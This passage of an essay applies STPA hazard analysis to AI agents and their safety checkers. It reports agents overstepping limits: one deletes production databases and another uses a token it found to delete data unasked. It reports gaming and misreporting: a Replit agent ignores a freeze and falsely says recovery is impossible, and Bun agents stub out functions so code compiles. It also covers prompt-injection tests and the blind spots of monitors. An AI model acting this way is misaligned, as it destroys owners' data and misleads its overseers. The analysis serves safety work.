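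All these completion rates come from tests with attacks. Without an attack, a checker has no wasted steps to prevent, and its false alarms can only hinder the agent's work. Mou and colleagues ran the guarded agents only on AgentHarm's malicious requests, so they didn't measure how much work would be lost on the harmless requests where TS-Guard flags nearly half of the calls.

### Missing, late and misordered calls

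TS-Bench sorts unsafe calls by cause (a malicious request or an injected instruction) and by form (a harmful tool, or a harmless tool with risky arguments). Both forms fall into the same STPA category, commands that are unsafe to give, and the benchmark has no labels for the other three categories.

No entry can be labeled as a missing call, because every entry is a call that an agent proposed. TS-Guard also runs only when an agent proposes a call, and its instructions restrict it, in three places, to judging the current action. If the calendar agent moves the meeting and finishes without emailing Bob, TS-Guard has no opportunity to flag the missing email.

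A checker could catch some omissions at a later step. If an airline assistant skips an identity check and then proposes a cancellation, the checker could see from the history that the check is missing and object to the cancellation. The fault then appears as a command given in the wrong context. The forgotten email to Bob would have been the last step, so there is no later call for a checker to object to.

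A checker could notice a wrong order in the same way, since the history lists the earlier calls in sequence. But TS-Guard isn't trained to flag one, because a misordered call for a harmless request is labeled "safe". Lateness is harder to detect because the logs contain the agent's thoughts, calls and results but no clock times, so an email sent an hour late looks the same as one sent on time. Duration raises the first problem again, because an alarm stays off too long when the call to switch it back on is missing.

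Developers could close part of this gap by running the checker once more when the agent declares that it has finished, which the agents in these tests do with a line marked as the final answer. The checker could then look for any call that the request or the hazard list requires but the history lacks. This final check would still be in time to email Bob, but it might be too late for a pan left on a burner.

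### Language models that write the analysis

A language model can also fill in the four columns itself instead of giving a verdict on each call. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. Experts had already published STPA results for both.

ChatGPT missed some of the experts' unsafe control actions when it did the whole analysis from a single request. It found all of them and added more when the researchers took it through the stages one at a time. Results were best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question. However, the published lists were a fairly easy standard to meet. For example, one entry for the brake is "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard", with no context given.

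Qi and colleagues also compared three ways of wording the question to ChatGPT for 38 commands in the electricity system. One was a plain question, one followed general advice on writing prompts, and one named the parts of an unsafe control action and the STPA categories, though its list of categories left out commands given in the wrong order. The STPA wording produced the largest share of correct answers, 9 percentage points more than the plain question and 6 more than the general advice. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than the general advice.

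Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, expanded the categories into a six-item checklist: a command can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. They used GPT-4o to apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholder groups, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The search for hazards took a few minutes, cost less than two dollars, and found at least one hazard they say they would not otherwise have thought of: the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

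Fifty hazards is five times the Handbook's upper limit, and some of the later entries are vague. One entry, about the data scientists who update the app's language model, lists "inefficiency, poor performance, user frustration" as possible effects of delayed actions but doesn't specify when a delay would be dangerous. The position paper doesn't measure accuracy, and it warns developers against relying on a language model for the whole analysis.

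Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the model more information in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Engineers write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o receives all of this, including the diagram as an image, and produces 50 entries at a time. An engineer then discards the bad ones. The researchers cite two earlier studies in which about half or less of the model's output was correct. They report high accuracy for their own version, which they tested on a case from the STPA Handbook.

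The share of entries that an engineer accepts shows how many the model invented or got wrong, but not how many it missed. A model that wrote only three obvious entries could score 100%. The Handbook has also been public since 2018, so GPT-4o may have learned the published answers during training. Neither this study nor the two before it shows what share of an expert's findings a model from 2026 would miss.

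### STPA applied to the analysis tool

A tool that writes hazard analyses can also cause harm, for example if an engineer trusts an analysis with a serious gap. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) describes an STPA tool whose developers applied STPA to the tool itself and called the result "meta-STPA".

The tool first has the model propose the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. A conventional program then creates four empty slots for each command, one per category, so the model doesn't have to recall the categories. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why the category doesn't apply.

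When the developers analysed the tool, the controllers included the language model, the program that checks its output and the engineer on call. They identified these hazards, among others:

- The tool doesn't log a call to the language model, so nobody can later find out where an entry came from.
- Someone has tampered with the description of the system under analysis, and the planted text steers the model away from a hazard.
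- Two models name the same controller differently, and the software that compares their answers reports total disagreement.

The first is a withheld command. The third had happened in an earlier version, which compared names literally. The developers turned the findings into 29 rules. Eight govern the machinery, such as the logs, and 21 how the model writes, for example by requiring a measurable condition in every safety constraint.

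They then gave the model 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses, such as ones with invented safety standards. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with the 21 writing rules, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. General principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect (1.05). The developers wrote the scoring rubric themselves, and no outside safety engineers have scored the answers.

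When Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool, their output covered all eight machinery rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered only three. The prompt already contained the eight rules, and most of them specify which fault to list, so this result is less convincing as evidence for the developers' conclusion that a capable model can work out the rules from the tool's design. Runs with no rules in the prompt provide better evidence. In those, the two weaker models covered 4.7 of the eight on average.

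The developers also argue that the models weren't just repeating the rules, because the weaker pair's analyses of three hardware systems covered none of the eight. But with the same rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's analyses of an infusion pump covered 3.7 of the eight on average. All these counts come from a keyword search, which can miss a paraphrase or count a passing mention. The developers report that stronger rules led to better coverage in an earlier experiment, but not when they repeated it.

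### When planner and checker miss the same things

A planner and a checker built on similar models may share blind spots. Suppose a planner makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 200 plans. A checker that misses 10% of them lets one through. If the checker has learned the same false assumptions as the planner and misses 60% of them, it lets six through. A benchmark based on other agents' mistakes would still show a 10% miss rate.

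Mou and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but some of their results bear on it. They ran four checkers with both the GPT-4o agent and the Qwen2.5-14B agent. The table below leaves out one of them, Safiron, which let through more than 60% of the attacks on ASB with either agent. TS-Guard and ShieldAgent-THU both derive from Qwen2.5-7B, so they are relatives of the Qwen agent. GPT-4o mini is a relative of the GPT-4o agent. These are the percentages of attacks on ASB that succeeded:

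| Checker | Planted in the request: GPT-4o agent | Planted in the request: Qwen agent | Planted in a tool's output: GPT-4o agent | Planted in a tool's output: Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 95 | 80 | 87 |
| TS-Guard | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 19 | 45 | 16 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 24 | 19 | 23 |

With ShieldAgent-THU as the reviewer, more than twice as many attacks succeeded against the agent built on a related model as against the unrelated agent. With GPT-4o mini, the related agent did worse against one kind of attack and slightly better against the other. With TS-Guard, there was almost no difference between the agents, so special training may matter more than whether the reviewer and agent are related. ShieldAgent-THU's result may also be due to the Qwen agent ignoring more of its feedback, since feedback is all that ShieldAgent-THU gives the agent. The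 attacks came from outside, so the table provides little evidence about mistakes that a planner makes by itself.

The labels could also conceal a checker's blind spots. GPT-4o generated many of the agent logs. It also sorted AgentDojo's tools into those that serve the user and those that serve the attacker, and it was one of three models that voted on the AgentAlign labels used in training. People agreed with about 90% of the AgentAlign labels. But if GPT-4o overlooks a kind of harm in AgentDojo, the label can contain the same error, and a checker that also overlooks that harm will be scored as correct.

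A checker from another company may still miss the same problems as the model that wrote the plan. In the meta-STPA experiments, four models from three companies analysed the tool, and the developers counted how many of the 21 writing rules each analysis reflected. Claude Sonnet 4 covered 17 and the other three models added none, so all four missed the same four rules. This doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, because some of the rules concern things like asking the engineer for clarification, which might not show up in a list of hazards.

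Fixed slots for the four categories ensure that a model considers whether each listed command could be missing or late, but they don't help with commands the model never listed. When five models analysed the same three hardware systems with this tool, GPT-4o's analyses averaged 45 slots and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 183. At four slots per command, GPT-4o covered every category for only about 11 commands per analysis, compared with about 46 for Claude Sonnet 4.

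Slots can also lead a model to invent entries. In its analysis of the tool, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and never answered that a category didn't apply. But some of the tool's commands, such as distributing a report, are discrete, so their duration category should normally be empty.

TS-Guard's instructions list the same nine general kinds of risk for every agent, such as privacy leakage and financial loss. An independent hazard list, which a person writes for the particular task before seeing the plan, can be more specific and doesn't inherit the planner's omissions, although it may have gaps of its own. The calendar agent's list includes "an attendee has the wrong time for a meeting". If a checker had to explain how the plan prevents this before the agent finished, it would have to look for the email to Bob.

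## Coding agents: a deleted database and a very large migration

Coding agents, which write programs and run commands for a developer, choose many of their commands while they work, and a reviewer can judge only the commands they are shown. On the evening of 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) and added details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

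### A four-step plan with no deletion in it

Grigorev wanted to move a second project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He planned to move the existing pages, move the management of the domain name, install a new version of the site on a subdomain, and switch the main domain to it once everything worked. None of these steps deletes anything, and the last already has a sensible condition.

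He used the agent Claude Code and Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a *state file*. The command *plan* lists the changes Terraform would make, *apply* makes them, and *destroy* deletes everything listed in the state file. The effect of *destroy* therefore depends on the state file, which isn't named in the command.

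Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep them separate.

The table below is the author's reading of his two accounts. H-1 is that the course platform or its data is missing, and H-2 is that AWS runs resources nobody needs.

| | Who | Action | Category | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grigorev | Doesn't copy the state file to his new laptop | Withheld | Terraform is about to run there (H-2) |
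| 2 | Agent | Runs *apply* | Given | The state file is empty, so Terraform starts building everything again (H-2) |
| 3 | Grigorev | Stops it | Too late | Some duplicates already exist (H-2) |
| 4 | Agent | Deletes duplicates through AWS | None | Only duplicates disappear, as far as the accounts show |
| 5 | Grigorev | Points the agent to an archive with the old state file | Too early | The cleanup isn't finished (H-1) |
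| 6 | Agent | Unpacks the archive over the current state file | Given | The agent may still use Terraform for the cleanup (H-1) |
| 7 | Agent | Runs *destroy* | Given | The state file now lists the course platform (H-1) |
| 8 | Grigorev | Doesn't stop it | Withheld | The same (H-1) |

The command that deleted the database, action 7, was not in the four-step plan. The agent issued it while cleaning up after an earlier mistake, so nobody could have caught it by reviewing the plan.

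Grigorev had a chance to catch the *destroy* command as a single action. In his written account, the agent said it would run *destroy* because this was cleaner than deleting resources through AWS, and he didn't stop it. In the interview, he said the agent suggested the command and he agreed. Either way, he expected the state file to list only the duplicates, in which case *destroy* would have been the right command.

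Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation. But Grigorev mentions an "auto-approve" command in his timeline, and he had also turned off the agent's own permission checks. The same setting had already caused a problem at action 2, when Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six, and the agent began creating them while he was still wondering why.

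AWS deleted the database's automatic backups along with it. Grigorev teaches Terraform, but he hadn't known this would happen. AWS found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

### Loss scenarios

"The agent runs *destroy* when the state file lists the course platform [H-1]" is a complete unsafe control action, but it doesn't explain how the situation came about. That explanation belongs in a loss scenario, which analysts write in STPA's fourth stage.

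*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) separates unsafe commands given when the controller received wrong feedback from those given when the feedback was right. Action 2 is the first kind, because the empty state file wrongly indicated that no infrastructure existed. Fortune (2026) calls this setup mistake the root cause of the deletion, but by itself the mistake had produced only duplicates.

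The correct information was available at action 7, since the agent had unpacked the file itself, so the analyst has to ask why the controller would still give the command. Thomas's list of possible causes includes a wrong process model and a faulty update to that model. Both fit here, because the cleanup had started with one state file and continued with another. This explanation is well documented for Grigorev, who says he didn't notice the change. It is a guess for the agent, because the reason it gave, that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, applied equally to the duplicates and the course platform.

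If the input that misled a controller came from another unsafe control action, Thomas has the analyst record that action too. The search for causes therefore leads from action 7 back to actions 6, 5 and 1.

Loss scenarios also cover correct commands that are carried out incorrectly. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a Navy pilot gave the command to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. A reviewer who knew only the pilot's command would have approved it.

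Action 5 can also be read this way. Grigorev wanted the agent to compare the new resources with those in the archive, which was a sensible way to tell duplicates from originals. The agent replaced the state file instead. Grigorev blames himself for mentioning the archive too early, but another analyst could say that he gave a correct command and the agent carried it out wrongly.

The distinction affects the repair because, under a rule that only banned running *destroy*, the agent could still have deleted the database through AWS, as it was already doing with the duplicates. Grigorev addressed several causes. He moved the state file to shared storage so that a new laptop can't start with an empty one, stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Thomas suggests similar protections for the Mars Polar Lander, such as a mechanical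 lock that keeps the engines on until the craft has landed.

### Commands that nobody reviewed

Two other well-known deletions began outside any reviewed plan. On 24 April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When some login details didn't match, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Without being asked to delete anything, it then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

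PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Railway's software required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for a stop command. The backups were on the same volume, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and that the agent admitted ignoring an instruction to show him every proposed change first. The freeze was a correct command that the agent didn't follow. The agent also claimed that recovery was impossible, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function. Lemkin therefore had wrong feedback about rollback, the one command that might still have helped.

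Afterwards, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty. Such statements can suggest loss scenarios, but a language model composes them after the event, and they may not describe what caused the command. Newer models still make such mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a working system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

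A reviewer can check everything the executor is able to do, as well as the planned steps. For the PocketOS task, it would have been useful to ask whether any password or token within the agent's reach could delete production data. To answer that, someone would have had to find the token and learn what Railway allowed it to do.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. PocketOS had rules against unrequested destructive commands, and Lemkin had declared a freeze. Grigorev concludes that an agent should have no access to production. He hasn't fully followed this advice, because he considers separate AWS accounts too much work for a one-person project.

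### 535,496 lines in 11 days

The next case is much larger, and the agents mostly succeeded. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, he used AI agents to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says this took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with him as the only engineer supervising. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

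Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he has an interest in the project's success. Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic ships the new version.

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. To read it once in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read

535,496 / 11 ≈ 48,700 lines a day,

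or about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. The new code added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice as many. At a more realistic 500 lines an hour, the Zig code alone would take 134 eight-hour days. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he can't have read all of it. He relied on other checks:

- He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. Other agents recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read them too.
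- Agents translated three files as a trial before they started on all 1,448.
- Two AI reviewers looked for faults in every change, and another agent made the corrections. The reviewers had separate working texts and didn't see the writer's reasoning.
- The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which agents then fixed.
- Bun's existing tests had to pass on six platforms. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

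The tests were especially useful because people had developed them for the old version, and because they are in TypeScript, which Bun can run whether its own code is in Zig or Rust. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

At least 19 faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Two fit the STPA categories closely. One was a withheld command. The agents had put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so the operation ran when developers tested the code but not for users. The other was a command with too small an amount. A temporary value of 64 stayed in the code where the original had 2,048 or more, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272.

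### Ten coarse steps

The work consisted of 6,502 commits, which are saved sets of changes. Asking the four questions about each commit would require 26,008 answers, or about 433 hours at a minute each. A reviewer could instead apply them to a ten-step plan, which the author condensed from Sumner's account, with one danger for each step. H-1 is that people use a version of Bun that crashes or behaves wrongly. H-2 is that finished work disappears.

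| Step | A way for it to be unsafe | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the translation guide | A wrong rule spreads to every file (H-1) | Given |
| 2. Record how long data must stay in memory | The record comes after the translation, so agents have to guess (H-1) | Wrong order |
| 3. Translate three files as a trial | Without a trial, a flaw in the guide can recur in 1,448 files (H-1) | Withheld |
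| 4. Translate all files | One agent's command removes another's work (H-2) | Given |
| 5. Fix the compiler errors | Agents empty the functions that don't compile (H-1) | Given |
| 6. Get Bun's commands running | Work ends when the program starts, with some commands still broken (H-1) | Stopped too soon |
| 7. Pass the tests on one machine | Agents weaken tests that fail (H-1) | Given |
| 8. Pass the tests on six platforms | Work ends when Linux passes but Windows doesn't (H-1) | Stopped too soon |
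| 9. Merge the new code | Nobody has confirmed that all the tests ran (H-1) | Too early |
| 10. Release it to all users | A trial release hasn't yet exposed the remaining faults (H-1) | Too early |

A full review would have 40 answers, which one person could complete in an afternoon. It would also direct attention to decisions with large effects, since a wrong rule in step 1 could affect every file. Merging and releasing are separate steps because Sumner merged the code when he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it.

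STPA analysts also start from a broad concept, but Leveson and Thomas have them refine the analysis as engineers add detail to the design. Thomas refines his loss scenarios the same way. A reviewer who approves ten coarse steps but doesn't review the detail added later has done only the first part of this process.

### How an approved step can go wrong in its details

Step 4, "translate all files", went wrong within about two minutes, when several agents were working in the same folder. One ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran one that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. Each command can be ordinary for a programmer working alone, but here the agents were interfering with each other's files. Sumner stopped the interference with a rule that agents could use the version-control program only to commit specific files.

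Step 5 went wrong in another way. Sumner had asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, and some of them replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, as the step required, but the stand-ins would have done nothing when the program ran. He changed the AI reviewers' instructions so that they rejected such workarounds.

A reviewer of the coarse plan might have predicted either problem, especially if they knew that the agents shared a folder. The fault involving the check that Rust leaves out of release versions seems much harder to predict. It came from one line whose equivalent in Zig was correct, and a plan at the level of "translate all files" has no entry for such a fault.

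A verdict on a coarse step generally doesn't apply to its details. If a step expands into *N* actions, each with a probability *p* of causing a fault that later checks miss, the expected number of such faults is *N* × *p*. If *p* is 0.3%, ten actions will probably cause none, but 6,502 will cause about 20. Sumner's 19 known faults amount to one per 342 commits.

How much this matters depends on whether people can undo the result. The Bun team could correct a wrong filename limit in the next version, and nobody had to use the new code until it had passed the tests. If one of those 6,502 actions had deleted the only copy of a customer database, a low average fault rate would have mattered little. A coarse review therefore suits a translation in a separate copy better than work on a live system.

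Rules that apply to every action within a step can recover some of the lost detail. For example, a program can enforce "Commit only specific files" thousands of times. Sumner wrote his rules after seeing what went wrong, which was acceptable because the agents had only just started. With a live database, someone has to think of the rule before anything goes wrong.

### A planner that knows more than its reviewer

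The Bun project had a reviewer who understood the program better than almost anyone. Often the planner will know more than the person who has to approve its plan. Suppose an agent proposes to replace a company's customer database and delete the old one. The four questions then require different kinds of knowledge:

| Category | What the reviewer must know | For the customer database |
|---|---|---|
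| Withheld | What happens if nobody gives the command | How soon a full disk would stop new orders |
| Given | Every important effect of the command in the state at that time | Whether other programs still use the old database, and whether its backups disappear with it |
| Wrong time or order | What each step needs from earlier ones, and how quickly conditions change | Whether all records have been copied, including those that customers add in the meantime |
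| Stopped too soon or applied too long | What shows that a lasting action is complete, and what harm builds up while it continues | How long both databases must run side by side, and when their records will start to disagree |

"Given" is sometimes the easiest of these to check, because software can preview a command's direct effects, as Terraform does with its list of resources. No similar preview exists for withholding a command. The reviewer has to predict how the whole system will develop without it, which is harder when steps are missing from the plan. To check timing, the reviewer needs to know how the steps depend on each other, which may not be written down. To check duration, they need a sign that the action has done enough.

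A reviewer who lacks this knowledge can ask the planner. But a planner that has wrongly concluded that all records have been copied will give the same reassuring answer as one that is right, and a deceptive planner could give it too. The reviewer may therefore fill in all four columns without any independent evidence.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally that people can't tell by inspecting a far more capable AI's plan whether its consequences will be good, because the plan may work through parts of the world they don't understand. On this view, approving the plan means trusting the AI that produced it.

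### Conditions that a reviewer can check

The reply is that some conditions must hold for any acceptable version of the plan, whatever its purpose. For example, a company could require a tested backup before every deletion of important data. If *S* means "the deletion is acceptable" and *B* means "someone has successfully restored a recent backup that the deletion can't affect", then

S → B, and therefore ¬B → ¬S.

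A reviewer who finds that there is no such backup can refuse the deletion without understanding why the agent proposed it. But *B* being true isn't enough to approve the deletion, which may still be a mistake, although the company can probably recover most of the data.

Grigorev now runs a test like this every night. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m., and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it. The program then runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in a table, to confirm that the database works. Someone who knows nothing about Terraform could understand the result, though a row count doesn't prove that the data is complete. The routine ends by deleting the previous night's copy, and that deletion needs checking too. Grigorev also keeps backups in file storage that don't depend on the database or on Terraform.

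At PocketOS, the same requirement would have exposed the problem in advance, because the recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

Another condition is that *D* ∩ *P* must be empty, where *D* is the set of resources a command would delete and *P* is the set of resources that production needs. A program could have checked this just before the agent ran *destroy* and found the course database in both sets, without needing to know how the state file had changed. Someone has to keep *P* up to date, and it has to come from a source that the agent can't overwrite.

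Bun's tests are conditions of the same kind. A translation that fails them is probably wrong, but one that passes can still have faults, like the 19 that got through.

These checks limit how much the reviewer has to trust the planner, but Yudkowsky's argument still applies to harm that none of them covers. A fully reversible deletion might still remove records that a hospital needs during the next hour. A planner that knows which conditions the reviewer will check could meet them all and do harm in another way.

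In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler suggests dividing the work among several AI systems instead of relying on one to plan and act. Some systems would propose competing plans and others would criticise them. People would choose among the plans, and separate systems would carry out limited tasks under supervision. A reviewer who misses a flaw in a plan may still be able to confirm it once a critic points it out. For instance, a critic could object that deleting the database also deletes its backups, and the reviewer could check this in the provider's documentation.

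Sumner's workflows had some of this structure, since the AI reviewers didn't write the code they checked. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. But the writers and reviewers were all instances of Claude, so they could share blind spots. Drexler's proposal depends on critics that differ enough to find each other's mistakes and don't cooperate with the planner to hide them.
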